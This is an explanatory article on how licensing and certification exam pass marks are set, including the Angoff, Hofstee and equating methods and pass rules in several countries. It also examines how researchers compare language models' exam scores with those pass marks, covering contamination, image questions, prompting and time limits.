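# Professional licensing exam pass marks as a measure of AI competence, and the missing measure of top experts

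## What is a pass mark, and how did it become a yardstick for AI?

A professional licence is permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court. Governments restrict these occupations because the public can rarely judge a surgeon or a lawyer in advance, and a bad choice can do serious harm. Candidates usually need a degree, a period of supervised work and a pass in a licensing exam. Certifications also have a syllabus, an exam and a pass mark, but a company or a professional association issues them, and people can often do the work without one. AI researchers use both kinds of exam and mostly treat them alike.

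A licensing exam is meant to keep people who don't know enough out of a profession. *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, a study of the exams for physical therapists, occupational therapists and speech-language pathologists, links those exams to practitioner competence and patient safety. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) describe medical licensing exams as a check on "minimum competency" for independent practice. Neither purpose requires ranking the people who pass. A regulator only needs to decide whether each candidate passes, so a surgeon who passed by one question holds the same licence as the top scorer. The pass mark is the lowest passing score, which psychometricians, specialists in measuring ability by tests, call the cut score.

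In principle, the pass mark is the score that a minimally competent candidate, someone only just fit to practise, would get. A panel or an authority sets it through a procedure called standard setting. Because the questions change between sittings and some sets are harder than others, many exam boards also apply equating, a statistical adjustment that makes scores on different versions comparable. They then report a scaled score instead of the number of correct answers. Some boards add a subject floor, a minimum score in each subject as well as overall. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in Japan's national medical exam, which requires at least 160 points in the sections it designates as essential, however well a candidate does on the rest. The exam also has a few "taboo" answers, and candidates who choose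 more than three of them fail regardless of their score.

### Four human reference points

A human baseline is any human result that researchers compare with a model's score. For a professional exam, a writer might mean at least four things by the term, and they can differ widely.

The pass mark reflects a decision about the weakest acceptable entrant. It is a human baseline only in a loose sense, because it need not be the score of any actual person or group. The average candidate's score is a measured mean over everyone who sat the exam, including those who failed. In this literature, "ordinary practitioner" should mean a licensed, working member of the profession, picked without regard to skill, who may not have opened a textbook in ten years. A top practitioner is someone to whom colleagues send their hardest cases. The expert ceiling is the level such people achieve on the same tasks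 under stated conditions.

An invented exam for licensing harbour pilots has 200 questions and a pass mark of 120. The year's candidates average 138 after months of preparation. A researcher pays sixty working pilots, drawn at random from the register, to sit the exam without revising, and they average 128. Five pilots whom the profession regards as its best average 184. Two language models then take the exam. Model A scores 150 and Model B scores 131.

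| Reference point | Score out of 200 | Model A (150) | Model B (131) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 120 | 30 above | 11 above |
| Ordinary practitioner | 128 | 22 above | 3 above |
| Average candidate | 138 | 12 above | 7 below |
| Top practitioner | 184 | 34 below | 53 below |

Both models have passed. Model B scores higher than working pilots but lower than average candidates, so one newspaper could correctly report that it beat humans and another that it lost to them. If the researcher never recruits the five best pilots, the table has no last row, and Model A appears to have beaten every human on the list.

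The order of the rows also varies between exams. For the Japanese medical exam, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues give a pass mark of 221 out of 300 and an average student score of about 230, only slightly higher (the models they tested scored about 290). In Thailand, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock bar exam for 42 law students and legal practitioners who were preparing for the real one, described in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. The conventional pass mark was 15 out of 30 and the group averaged 12.04, so a model could have beaten the average candidate and still failed. The best candidate scored 21.

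Deciding which row a real study belongs in also takes some care. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* compares ChatGPT with 153 "physicians", who were the people who sat the spring 2025 Polish specialist exam in cardiology. They averaged 72.5% on 120 questions from the exam, and ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These doctors are a more demanding comparison than medical students, but their average shows how a typical candidate does on a specialty exam. The study includes no scores from established cardiologists, ordinary or outstanding.

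### How exams became benchmarks

Language models came close to a pass mark in the winter of 2022–23. A few weeks after ChatGPT's public release, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested it on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, a three-part series that American doctors take between the early years of medical school and independent practice. They used sample questions from June 2022, later than the model's training data, to guard against contamination, the presence of exam questions or answers in what a model learned from. They dropped every question with an image, which left about 350, and physicians marked each response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. ChatGPT scored "at or near the passing threshold" on all three parts. The threshold varies by year, and Kung and colleagues put it at about 60%.

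How near ChatGPT came to passing depends on how its indeterminate answers are counted. Kung and colleagues gave it the questions in three formats, which makes nine results across the three parts of the exam. Six of the nine exceed 60% if indeterminate answers are left out, but only one does, at 61.5%, if they are counted as wrong, as an examiner presumably would count them. On the first part, in the exam's own multiple-choice wording, counting them as wrong lowers accuracy from 55.8% to 36.1%, so "near" was generous. The surprise was still reasonable, because earlier models had scored between about 37% and 50% on an older collection of similar questions, and nobody had given ChatGPT special training in medicine.

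OpenAI included exam results in its announcement of GPT-4 in March 2023. The most widely repeated result came from a simulated American bar exam, where OpenAI placed the model near the 90th percentile, meaning it scored higher than about 90% of the comparison group. Later researchers disputed this percentile because it depends heavily on which group is chosen. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a study of the exam for operators of American nuclear reactors, still cites the figure as the bar exam result against which to compare other professions.

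National benchmarks followed quickly. They are attractive because a ministry already publishes several hundred professionally written questions with an official answer key and a pass mark, so a researcher can compare a model with humans without recruiting any. In *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) found 36 eligible studies from 2023 and 2024 alone. The studies came from 15 countries, with Germany, Japan and Poland contributing five each. Pooled accuracy was 72% across all models, 60% for GPT-3.5 and 81% for GPT-4.

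Kasagga and colleagues extended the count to June 2025. They pooled 120 evaluations from 41 studies in nine languages and reported that 13 of 16 models exceeded a 60% passing threshold. OpenAI's o1 had the highest estimated score, 95.4%, but this was based on only two evaluations, while GPT-4's estimate of 82.7% was based on 45. The three models that fell short were LLaMA-13B, a small open model from Meta, and two versions of GPT-3.5.

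That meta-analysis is a good record of how fast accuracy rose between 2023 and 2025, but it is less useful for judging which models would have obtained a licence, because Kasagga and colleagues applied the same 60% pass mark to every exam. Japan's pass mark of 221 out of 300 is about 74%, and the essential sections there require 80%. A model scoring 65% would therefore pass in the meta-analysis but fail in Japan. Results also varied more between individual exams than the pooled figure suggests. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, a review from October 2026 that mostly covers older models, reports that GPT-4 passed a critical care exam with 73.5% and failed one in ultrasound medicine with 58%. GPT-3.5 failed the Chinese pharmacist and nursing exams in each of five consecutive years.

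### One threshold, several names

As benchmarks multiplied, researchers began to describe the pass mark in ways that are hard to reconcile. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on questions from cybersecurity certifications, including those of the network equipment maker Cisco. For a human comparison, they used the typical passing score for such exams, about 80%, and called it a "human expert baseline". Two sentences later, they say it represents "the minimum competency expected of a certified professional". The abstract uses only the more flattering description, reporting that frontier models "achieve human expert level" in general networking and IT security.

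*KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 11,000 questions from ten Japanese healthcare licensing exams, from medicine to midwifery. It adopts the official passing criteria as "reference points for human-level performance". "Human-level" is vaguer than "expert", and most readers will take it to mean the level of an ordinary practitioner, which has its own row in the table above. The passing criteria belong in the row for the pass mark.

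*Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful description of what a pass mark means. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on 689 questions from the study guides for four American construction management certifications. The models averaged 82% and 83% across the four exams, against a common passing threshold of 70%. Xiong and colleagues write that reaching the threshold indicates performance comparable to that of a "minimally qualified human candidate", and they warn against equating a high score with professional competence. They also report that on one of the four exams, only 233 of 691 candidates (about 34%) passed in spring 2024, which suggests that the typical candidate for that exam scored below the pass mark.

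Suppose a model scores 82% on an exam with a pass mark of 80%. *CyberCertBench* would describe this as surpassing human experts, *KokushiMD-10* as reaching human level, and the construction study as doing slightly better than someone barely fit for the certificate. Only the last description follows from how a pass mark works. The other two may be true of a given model, but a researcher would have to test experts, or ordinary practitioners, to find out.

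Whether a pass mark is labelled as expert level or as a minimum also affects how to interpret a failing score. Keppler and colleagues applied their 80% line to exams from other issuers, and no model scored above 62.4% on one covering the security products of the company Fortinet. A model that falls short of expert level could still be a decent junior technician, but if the line represents the minimum, the models lack knowledge that every certificate holder should have.

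### Where models stand in late 2026

Published exam results lag behind the newest models. The most recent models tested on any exam described here are GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the Thai mock bar exam in early 2026. The laboratories have released stronger models since, so a failure reported below may be out of date. There are dozens of studies on medical exams but only a handful on law exams, and results for current models on accountancy exams are hard to find.

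AI models can now pass multiple-choice exams in medicine. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 the 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical licensing exams, with web search off. Accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 97.2%, and all four models passed both years under the official scoring rules, including the minimum for the essential sections. Contamination is unlikely to explain the scores, because the ministry released the 2025 questions and answers after the models' training data ended, and no model did significantly better on the 2019 exam.

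Spain's exams for entry to specialty training, which rank graduates competing for training posts rather than license them, show the same thing with slightly newer models. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in twelve configurations, on the January 2026 papers in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%), and the strongest ones bunched together just below the maximum. Psychometricians call this bunching a ceiling effect, and it hides the differences among strong performers. They would also say that the exam has little test information at that level, meaning that it measures ability there imprecisely.

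García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón also caution against treating a model's score as equivalent to evidence of human competence. Their concern is validity, the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. An interpretation that is valid for human candidates may not be valid for a model with the same score.

The Spanish medical exam ranks candidates, which allows a finer comparison than pass or fail. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) converts the scores of small open models into the ranks they would have earned among human candidates. Three models with between 14 and 27 billion parameters would have ranked between about 600th and 1,400th in 2024, high enough to choose plastic surgery or ophthalmology. The uncertainty on any one exam spans roughly 2,000 ranks, but even these rough placings show where the models fall among human candidates, which a pass alone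 would not.

Law is harder to summarise, partly because several bar exams consist of essays. Shin (2026) reports in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* that a model exceeded the official passing score under the exam's original question format and scoring rules. Shin had trained the model on a dataset built to replicate that format, so the result shows what targeted training can achieve but not how a general-purpose model would do.

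The Thai study has the most realistic marking of the group. Akarajaradwong and colleagues mixed essays by eight models with those of 42 human participants, and the examiners did not know that any model had taken part. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best human, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. All three passed by the published scores, although the number of passes given in the study's text is two. The other five models scored between 8 and 12 and failed. Each participant wrote three essays, each marked by one examiner, so a single severe grade could have changed a result as close as GPT-5.4 Pro's. When all three examiners marked a sample of the essays, they gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

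Taiwan's bar exam admits only candidates who rank in the top 33% and also exceed a fixed score, rather than everyone judged minimally competent. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) used language models to grade the answers and estimated the threshold for the legal subjects alone at about 350 points. Five models reached it. The best of them, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-235B, came close to the average score of admitted candidates, which is higher than the average of everyone who took the exam. No model reached the passing threshold on the separate exam Taiwan uses to select judges and prosecutors.

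## How is a pass mark set?

Examiners usually set the pass mark for a multiple-choice exam, the number of correct answers needed to pass, using a procedure that the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, they use it for the first part of the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and for the tests that the UK's General Medical Council gives to many doctors from abroad.

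### The Angoff method

The method needs a panel of judges from the profession, usually four to twenty. They first agree on what a minimally competent candidate is like. *ASI Angoff Article* (2021), a guide from BCRSP, the Canadian body that registers safety professionals, advises judges to think of the people they work with every day. A few are "superstars", others perform so poorly that perhaps they should not be practising, and those who only just qualify fall somewhere in between.

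Each judge then works through the exam alone and estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. The judges compare their estimates and discuss the ones that differ. Under instructions from the University of Edinburgh (2024), judges discuss a question when their highest and lowest estimates are more than 0.2 apart, then estimate again independently. The panel averages the final estimates for each question and adds up the averages. The total is the score the panel expects from a minimally competent candidate, and it becomes the pass mark.

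Three judges might give these estimates for an invented four-question exam:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Question 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Question 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The pass mark is 2.6 out of 4, or 65%. Under Edinburgh's rule, the judges would discuss only question 4. Ricker uses the spread of the judges' totals to measure how uncertain the mark is. The spread here is wide, since Judge A alone would have set the mark at 72.5% and Judge C at 57.5%.

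The pass mark depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the standard, so a mark of 65% doesn't mean that candidates need to know 65% of the subject. If the examiners replaced question 4 with one that borderline candidates get right nine times in ten, the mark would rise to 3.0, or 75%, for the same standard. An exam with a pass mark of 60% may therefore be more demanding than one with a pass mark of 75%.

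### What happens in the meeting

*Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (Kim, Kang and Park, 2022) recorded how a panel's pass mark changed as its members deliberated. Fourteen medical specialists judged the 320 questions of Korea's 2022 medical licensing exam, which 3,305 candidates had just taken. They used a simpler version of the Angoff method, in which a judge decides only whether the borderline candidate would get each question right. The work took 800 minutes over two days and five rounds of voting.

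The first round produced a mark of 217, which 88.2% of the candidates had reached. The judges then saw one another's votes and the pass rate those votes implied. In the following rounds the mark fell to 206, 200, 199 and finally 198, which 95.1% had reached. About 230 people would have failed under the first mark but passed under the last.

The judges' disagreement shrank at the same time. Kim and colleagues consider the panel's mark more defensible than the exam's official mark of 60%, or 192 correct answers, which they describe as a convention with no measured basis. That seems fair, since the panel at least looked at the questions. But the judges knew how many candidates would fail at each mark, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared view of an acceptable failure rate.

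Judges who don't discuss their ratings can disagree widely. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates separately rated the same 120 questions. The most lenient judge's estimates averaged 59% and the strictest judge's 81%, a difference of about 26 correct answers. Five language models given the same instructions and materials averaged 68.9%, compared with the faculty's 69.1%, and 52 of the 73 students passed under either mark. The models' estimates also tracked the questions' actual difficulty somewhat better (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.44 for the faculty). The study covered a single second-year exam, but it suggests that current models can estimate what a borderline student knows about as well as the people who usually do it.

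Critics of the Angoff method doubt that judges can estimate candidates' performance accurately enough. *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* cites evidence that judges overestimate how students will do on hard questions and underestimate how they will do on easy ones. This weakness helped lead the US National Research Council to call the method fundamentally flawed. Judges can be shown how past candidates performed to help correct their estimates. But McManus, Chis and colleagues (2014) say in *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* that such data tend to dominate the estimates, while estimates made without the data can be close to random.

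### The Hofstee compromise

The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee devised a method that explicitly includes the failure rate in the calculation. Judges state the lowest and highest pass marks they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. After the exam, the examiners plot the percentage of candidates who would fail at each possible mark, which gives a curve that rises with the mark. On the same graph, they draw a straight line from the point for the lowest mark and highest failure rate to the point for the highest mark and lowest failure rate. The pass mark is where the line crosses the curve.

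The Korean panel also tried the Hofstee method. Before their discussions, the judges would accept a pass mark between 61.4% and 70.4% and a failure rate between 3.4% and 11.3%. These limits gave a pass mark of 65%, or 208 correct answers, and a second attempt partway through the meeting gave 204. A candidate or model with 200 correct answers would pass under the official mark (192) and the panel's final Angoff mark (198), but fail under either Hofstee mark.

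The choice of method can change a pass mark by several percentage points. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had six professors use four methods to set a pass mark for the same 250 questions. The Angoff method gave 71.3%, Hofstee gave 62%, and two other methods gave 62.2% and 64.5%. The Angoff mark was above 70%, the highest pass mark considered acceptable in the Hofstee exercise.

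Some examiners combine the two methods. From 2002, the examiners for the MRCP(UK), a postgraduate exam for hospital doctors in Britain, took the acceptable range of marks from Angoff estimates. When the judges discussed each question, the strictest and most lenient had to explain their views first. The examiners fixed the acceptable range of pass rates in advance, at 30% to 40% for Part 1. If no mark in the acceptable range gave an acceptable pass rate, they used the nearer limit on the pass rate. McManus and colleagues report that this happened at only one of 16 sittings of Part 1, but at nine of 24 sittings of Part 2. At those nine, a prior decision about what share of doctors should pass determined the mark, regardless of the judges' estimates.

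### Equating

Convening a panel for every sitting is expensive, and its mark may drift. The MRCP(UK) switched to equating in 2008 for Part 1 and in 2010 for Part 2. Equating reuses some questions from earlier exams. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the reused questions but worse on the rest, they are probably just as able and the new questions are harder, so the pass mark should be lower.

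To make the adjustment exact, the examiners used the Rasch model, which puts candidates' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. The examiners first analysed all the Part 1 exams from 2004 to mid-2008 together, using results from British graduates, and set the scale so that candidates had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. They then compared the people who had passed the last of those exams with those who had failed, which put the pass mark at 521 on the new scale. At each later sitting, the examiners use the repeated questions to place the new exam on the same scale, then calculate the percentage of correct answers that corresponds to 521. That percentage varies between sittings, but the pass mark stays at 521 until the exam's board changes it.

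American bar examiners also rely on equating. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the exam that most states use, and its magazine, The Bar Examiner (2018), explains that if every candidate received credit for the same question, everyone's raw score would rise by a point and equating would cancel the gain.

McManus and colleagues found that Part 1 results predicted Part 2 results better after the MRCP(UK) switched to equating. But equating can't show that the original standard was right. The pass mark of 521 maintains a standard that was set in 2008 using a panel and a target pass rate.

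It also means an exam may have no fixed passing percentage to compare a model's score with. The 60% that Kung and colleagues used for ChatGPT is a rule of thumb. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, the exact figure differs between the exam's parts and between versions of the same part.

### How the US medical exam changes its standard

The USMLE's Management Committee reviews the standard for each part every three or four years. Its members include practising doctors, doctors in training, medical school faculty, people with experience on state medical boards, and members of the public. In December 2024 the committee reviewed Step 1, the first part of the exam. USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024) lists the evidence it considered:

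- recommendations from panels of doctors and educators with no ties to the USMLE, who had met in September and October
- surveys of state licensing representatives, directors of training programmes, medical school faculty and examinees, on whether the current standard was appropriate
- trends in examinees' performance
- the precision of the scores and its effect on who passes

The committee kept the Step 1 passing standard, which is 196 on a three-digit scale according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*. Candidates who have taken Step 1 since January 2022 learn only whether they passed.

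The committee has raised the pass mark for Step 2 CK, the written test of clinical knowledge, twice in recent years, based on the same kinds of evidence. The table combines USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2022* (2022) and *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025).

| Date of exam | Pass mark | Scores that changed from pass to fail |
|---|---|---|
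| 2014 to June 2022 | 209 | |
| July 2022 to June 2025 | 214 | 209 to 213 |
| From July 2025 | 218 | 214 to 217 |

A score of 216 was a pass on 30 June 2025 but a fail the next day. The announcements don't give the marks that the outside panels recommended or the weight that the committee gave to each kind of evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether the panels recommended an increase of four points or ten. This fits Ahn and Ahn's view in *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* (2007) that setting a pass mark is a complex policy-making process and shouldn't be mistaken for a mathematical technique.

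### Other pass rules

Many authorities don't derive a mark from the questions at all. They apply a fixed percentage, a quota, or several conditions at once.

| Exam | Rule for passing |
|---|---|
| Most Korean professional licences | An average of 60%, with at least 40% in every subject |
| Korean bar exam | A limited proportion of top scorers; the cut is usually near 900 of 1,660 points (54.2%) |
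| Japanese medical exam | An overall mark, 80% on essential questions, and few or no disqualifying answers |
| German state law exams | 4 of 18 points |
| American bar exam | A mark that each state sets for itself |

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the Korean rules in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, which tested models on 14 of the country's licensing exams. A candidate with a comfortable average can still fail by scoring below the minimum in one subject. For example, scores of 85, 80, 75 and 38 average 69.5%, but the 38 is disqualifying. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly higher overall accuracy than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, but it passed ten exams to Claude's twelve. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the need for balanced competence across subjects. That is plausible, although the same pattern would appear if o1 had earned its extra points on exams it would have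 passed anyway.

Japan uses disqualifying answers to catch a single choice that could seriously harm a patient, which neither an average nor a minimum score in each subject can do. Liu and colleagues included this rule in *KokushiMD-10* to measure high-risk errors separately from total scores.

Under a quota, whether a candidate passes depends partly on the other candidates. McManus and colleagues consider this generally unacceptable for a high-stakes exam, because the standard changes with the quality of the candidates. *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* argues instead that quotas are unfair only if groups of candidates differ significantly from year to year, which it calls unlikely. The Korean bar exam has a quota, so its usual cut of 900 points reflects how strong the competition has been. Hong and colleagues had to treat that cut as a fixed threshold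 to test their models, because models don't compete for places.

Germany's pass mark seems the firmest because it is written into federal law. A 1981 ordinance, reproduced by Justizportal Niedersachsen (*Verordnung über eine Noten- und Punkteskala*, 1981), describes the lowest passing grade as work that still meets average requirements despite its defects. It also forbids rounding when examiners combine grades, so an overall result of 3.99 falls below the passing grade. About 30% of candidates fail the first state exam, according to *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026).

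However, a fixed pass mark doesn't ensure that graders apply the same standard. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for a single answer were 6.47 points apart on average, which is more than the pass mark itself. An answer near the pass mark could easily pass with one grader and fail with another.

In the United States, each state's highest court decides what counts as a pass on the bar exam. The Bar Examiner reported that the states' pass marks in 2018 ranged from 129 to 145 on the 200-point scale of the multiple-choice section. A score of 137 on the same questions would have been high enough in some states and too low in others. Clients are unlikely to need that much more from a new lawyer in one state than in another. A claim that a model passed the bar exam is incomplete unless it names the state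 whose pass mark was used.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

An exam will pass some people who are not competent and fail some who are, wherever the mark is set. *Enhancing standard setting*, a guide for Angoff judges, calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative. Raising the mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, examiners need a more accurate exam.

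Passing an incompetent candidate mostly harms patients and clients. Failing a competent one can end a career after years of study and leaves the public with one fewer doctor or lawyer. The Bar Examiner describes protecting the public as the first goal of the state authorities. That goal is a reason to lean towards a higher mark, but it doesn't determine how many competent candidates a state should be willing to fail.

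Scores are also imprecise, because a candidate may be lucky or unlucky with the questions. USMLE's *Sample Step2CK passing score report* (2026) shows a score of 219, one point above the pass mark. The standard error is 8 points, so on a different set of questions about the same material, the candidate would score between 211 and 227 about two-thirds of the time. If the errors follow a normal curve centred on 219, this candidate would fail a repeat exam about 43% of the time, even with the same knowledge. A candidate with a score of 234 and the same standard error would fail only about 2% of the time.

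Examiners try to measure most precisely around the pass mark. The Bar Examiner explains that the National Conference of Bar Examiners wants questions suited to the range in which states set their pass marks. It avoids questions that every candidate would get right, because they don't help separate competent candidates from the rest.

Another response is to move the mark. Kassab and colleagues subtracted one standard error from the Angoff mark before deciding who passed. This lowered the faculty's mark by about 4.5 percentage points, from 69.1% to about 64.6%. Giving borderline students the benefit of the doubt makes sense in the second year of medical school, when they still have many exams to take before they treat anyone. A licensing authority that did the same would knowingly accept more false positives.

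### Does anyone know what minimum competence is?

The Angoff method assumes that judges can recognise a minimally competent practitioner. *Building a Better Bar*, a study of how American lawyers qualify, argues that the legal profession had never agreed on an evidence-based definition of minimum competence, despite more than a century of bar exams. Without a definition, nobody can know whether the exam measures the competence new lawyers need or is an artificial barrier to entry.

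To supply the missing evidence, the researchers held 50 focus groups, 41 with new lawyers and nine with people who supervise them. They concluded that minimum competence consists of twelve "building blocks". They found that multiple-choice questions bore little resemblance to the thinking lawyers do, and recommended replacing them with written tasks that resemble a new lawyer's work. They also recommended open-book exams with more time.

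The NCBE's researchers had already defended the exam's foundations in The Bar Examiner. A survey of newly licensed lawyers, commissioned by the NCBE in 2011–12, found that the topics and skills on its exams were highly relevant to entering the profession. Sixty-four law professors, practising lawyers and judges from 25 jurisdictions write the questions, and practitioners check each one for its relevance to a new lawyer. The researchers also argue that a common exam consistently measures graduates of very different law schools. Realistic simulations would cost more and cover fewer topics. Whether to allow books depends on whether every new lawyer should know certain principles without looking them up.

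The survey is good evidence about what to test, and expert judgement is a sensible way to turn a list of topics into questions. But neither determines how many questions a new lawyer must get right, and there is little agreement among the states, whose pass marks range from 129 to 145. An exam based on the twelve building blocks would still need a panel to decide how well a candidate has to perform. The best check on a pass mark would be to see how people on either side of it later perform, but McManus and colleagues found that hardly any studies had seriously tested a pass mark against later results.

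## How is a model scored against a pass mark?

A licensing authority tests people with its own questions, rules and examiners. To compare a language model with the pass mark, researchers have to reproduce as much of this as they can. They obtain the questions, deal with the images, prompt the model, grade its answers, apply the official rule and report a result. A choice at any of these steps can change whether the model passes.

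KMMLU-Pro, which Hong and colleagues built from the exams for 14 Korean licences, follows the official procedure more closely than most benchmarks do. Its 2,822 multiple-choice questions cover professions ranging from physician to customs broker.

### Obtaining the questions

The Korean government publishes past exam papers. Hong and colleagues downloaded them, used GPT-4o to turn the pages into text and paid 23 people to correct its mistakes. This took eight working days and cost about $14,000. The annotators didn't need to be doctors or lawyers, because the correct answers came from official documents.

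Copying questions from websites is easier but more likely to introduce errors. An earlier Korean benchmark, KMMLU, took its 35,000 questions from a site where people post old exams. Hong and colleagues found errors in about 7.7% of the questions. Some referred to a missing passage. The text of one still included a request for readers to help restore the damaged answer options, along with the correct answer, number 3.

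In the United States, researchers can't test models on the real medical licensing exam, the USMLE, because its questions are secret. *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment* (2023) points out that no AI system had taken the actual exam. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the USMLE. Researchers instead use the sample questions that the USMLE publishes or a larger collection called MedQA. Most of MedQA comes from commercial test-preparation sites, though some researchers describe it as USMLE questions, and nobody has matched its difficulty to the real exam.

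### Contamination

If the questions are contaminated, meaning the model saw them in training, its score partly measures memory. Hong and colleagues searched FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text, for wording that overlapped with their questions. They found matches for 1.9% of the old KMMLU questions but none for those in KMMLU-Pro, which they call contamination-free.

The check doesn't support such a strong claim. FineWeb2 is only a stand-in for the text that OpenAI or Anthropic used for training, and a search for identical wording would miss a paraphrase or a translation. For four of the licences, including those for physicians and lawyers, Hong and colleagues also used question sets that other researchers had described in 2024, which supply 823 of the 2,822 questions.

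Questions written after a model's training ended protect better against memorisation, so Hong and colleagues plan to replace theirs with each year's new exam. To detect memorisation, researchers can also alter old questions and check whether the score drops.

The American exam for nuclear reactor operators is unusual because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published most of the questions in advance. It took 40 of the 50 questions in each exam paper directly from a public bank, adapted five more from the bank and wrote five from scratch. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, the researchers used this bank to fine-tune (train further) Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters. Before training, they removed every bank question whose text matched a question in their 14 test papers. These matched 573 of the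 700 test questions, so otherwise the model would have trained on most of the exam. They left the bank versions of the adapted questions in the training data.

In this respect the test was harder for the model than for human candidates, who could study the whole question bank. The bank could also have been in Gemma's earlier training data, but Gemma answered only 52% of the questions correctly without fine-tuning, so it can't have memorized much.

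### Images

Exams for doctors and engineers include X-rays, graphs and diagrams. The KMMLU-Pro annotators described these images in words when they could and removed the remaining image questions. Both methods change the exam. An annotator who writes "fluid around the left lung" has already interpreted the X-ray, which is part of the candidate's work.

Leaving out questions with images usually raises the score of a model that can't process images. Yaneva and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT that had this limitation, giving it only the text of those questions. On the sample for Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, it averaged 63% on all 120 questions and 68% on the 93 without images.

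Leaving out image questions can raise or lower a model's score, so a researcher who does this can't assume the direction of the error. In the reactor study, the best version of the model scored 79.8% overall, just below the 80% pass mark, but 82.5% on the text-only questions. Leaving out the image questions would have turned a fail into a pass. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 71% on the questions with images and 47% on the rest, perhaps because the two sets covered different topics, so leaving out the image questions would have lowered its score.

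### Prompting

Hong and colleagues asked each model to reason step by step and finish with the word "Answer" and a letter. They wrote the prompt in Korean, like the questions. Some models did worse that way, so they tried those models in English too and reported whichever language gave the higher average.

The prompt language made little difference for most of these models. But Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 58% with the English prompt and 29% with the Korean one. Hong and colleagues noticed that the Llama-4 models ignored the requested ending and wrote "The best answer is" in English, so the lower score probably reflects formatting more than knowledge. Taking the better of two results is a reasonable way to find out what a model knows, but it favours the models in a comparison with human candidates, who can't sit the same paper twice and keep the higher mark.

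Whether a model passes also depends on its settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 10 of the 14 Korean exams when it answered directly and 12 when it reasoned first.

Most researchers can try several set-ups and see the scores before choosing one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave up that option when they tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. They ran the models after the human candidates had finished, with the same time limits and a single attempt, and had not seen the questions beforehand. They had already built a system that searched legislation and past rulings for each question, and had tuned it on five earlier exams.

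With the system's help, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on those earlier exams and 74% on the real one. The examiners said the difficulty had changed, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers later tried other set-ups on the same 50 questions, and GPT-4.1 scored 72% with no search and 84% with a simpler search. They could have reported 84% if they had been free to choose a set-up after seeing the answers.

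The time limit also lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's score. The model submitted only 30 answers in the hour, because the search system needed many requests and Anthropic limits how fast a customer can send them. It got 20 right, which is 67% of the questions it answered but 40% of the exam. Benchmarks rarely have a time limit, so the model would normally have received the higher score.

### Reading the answers

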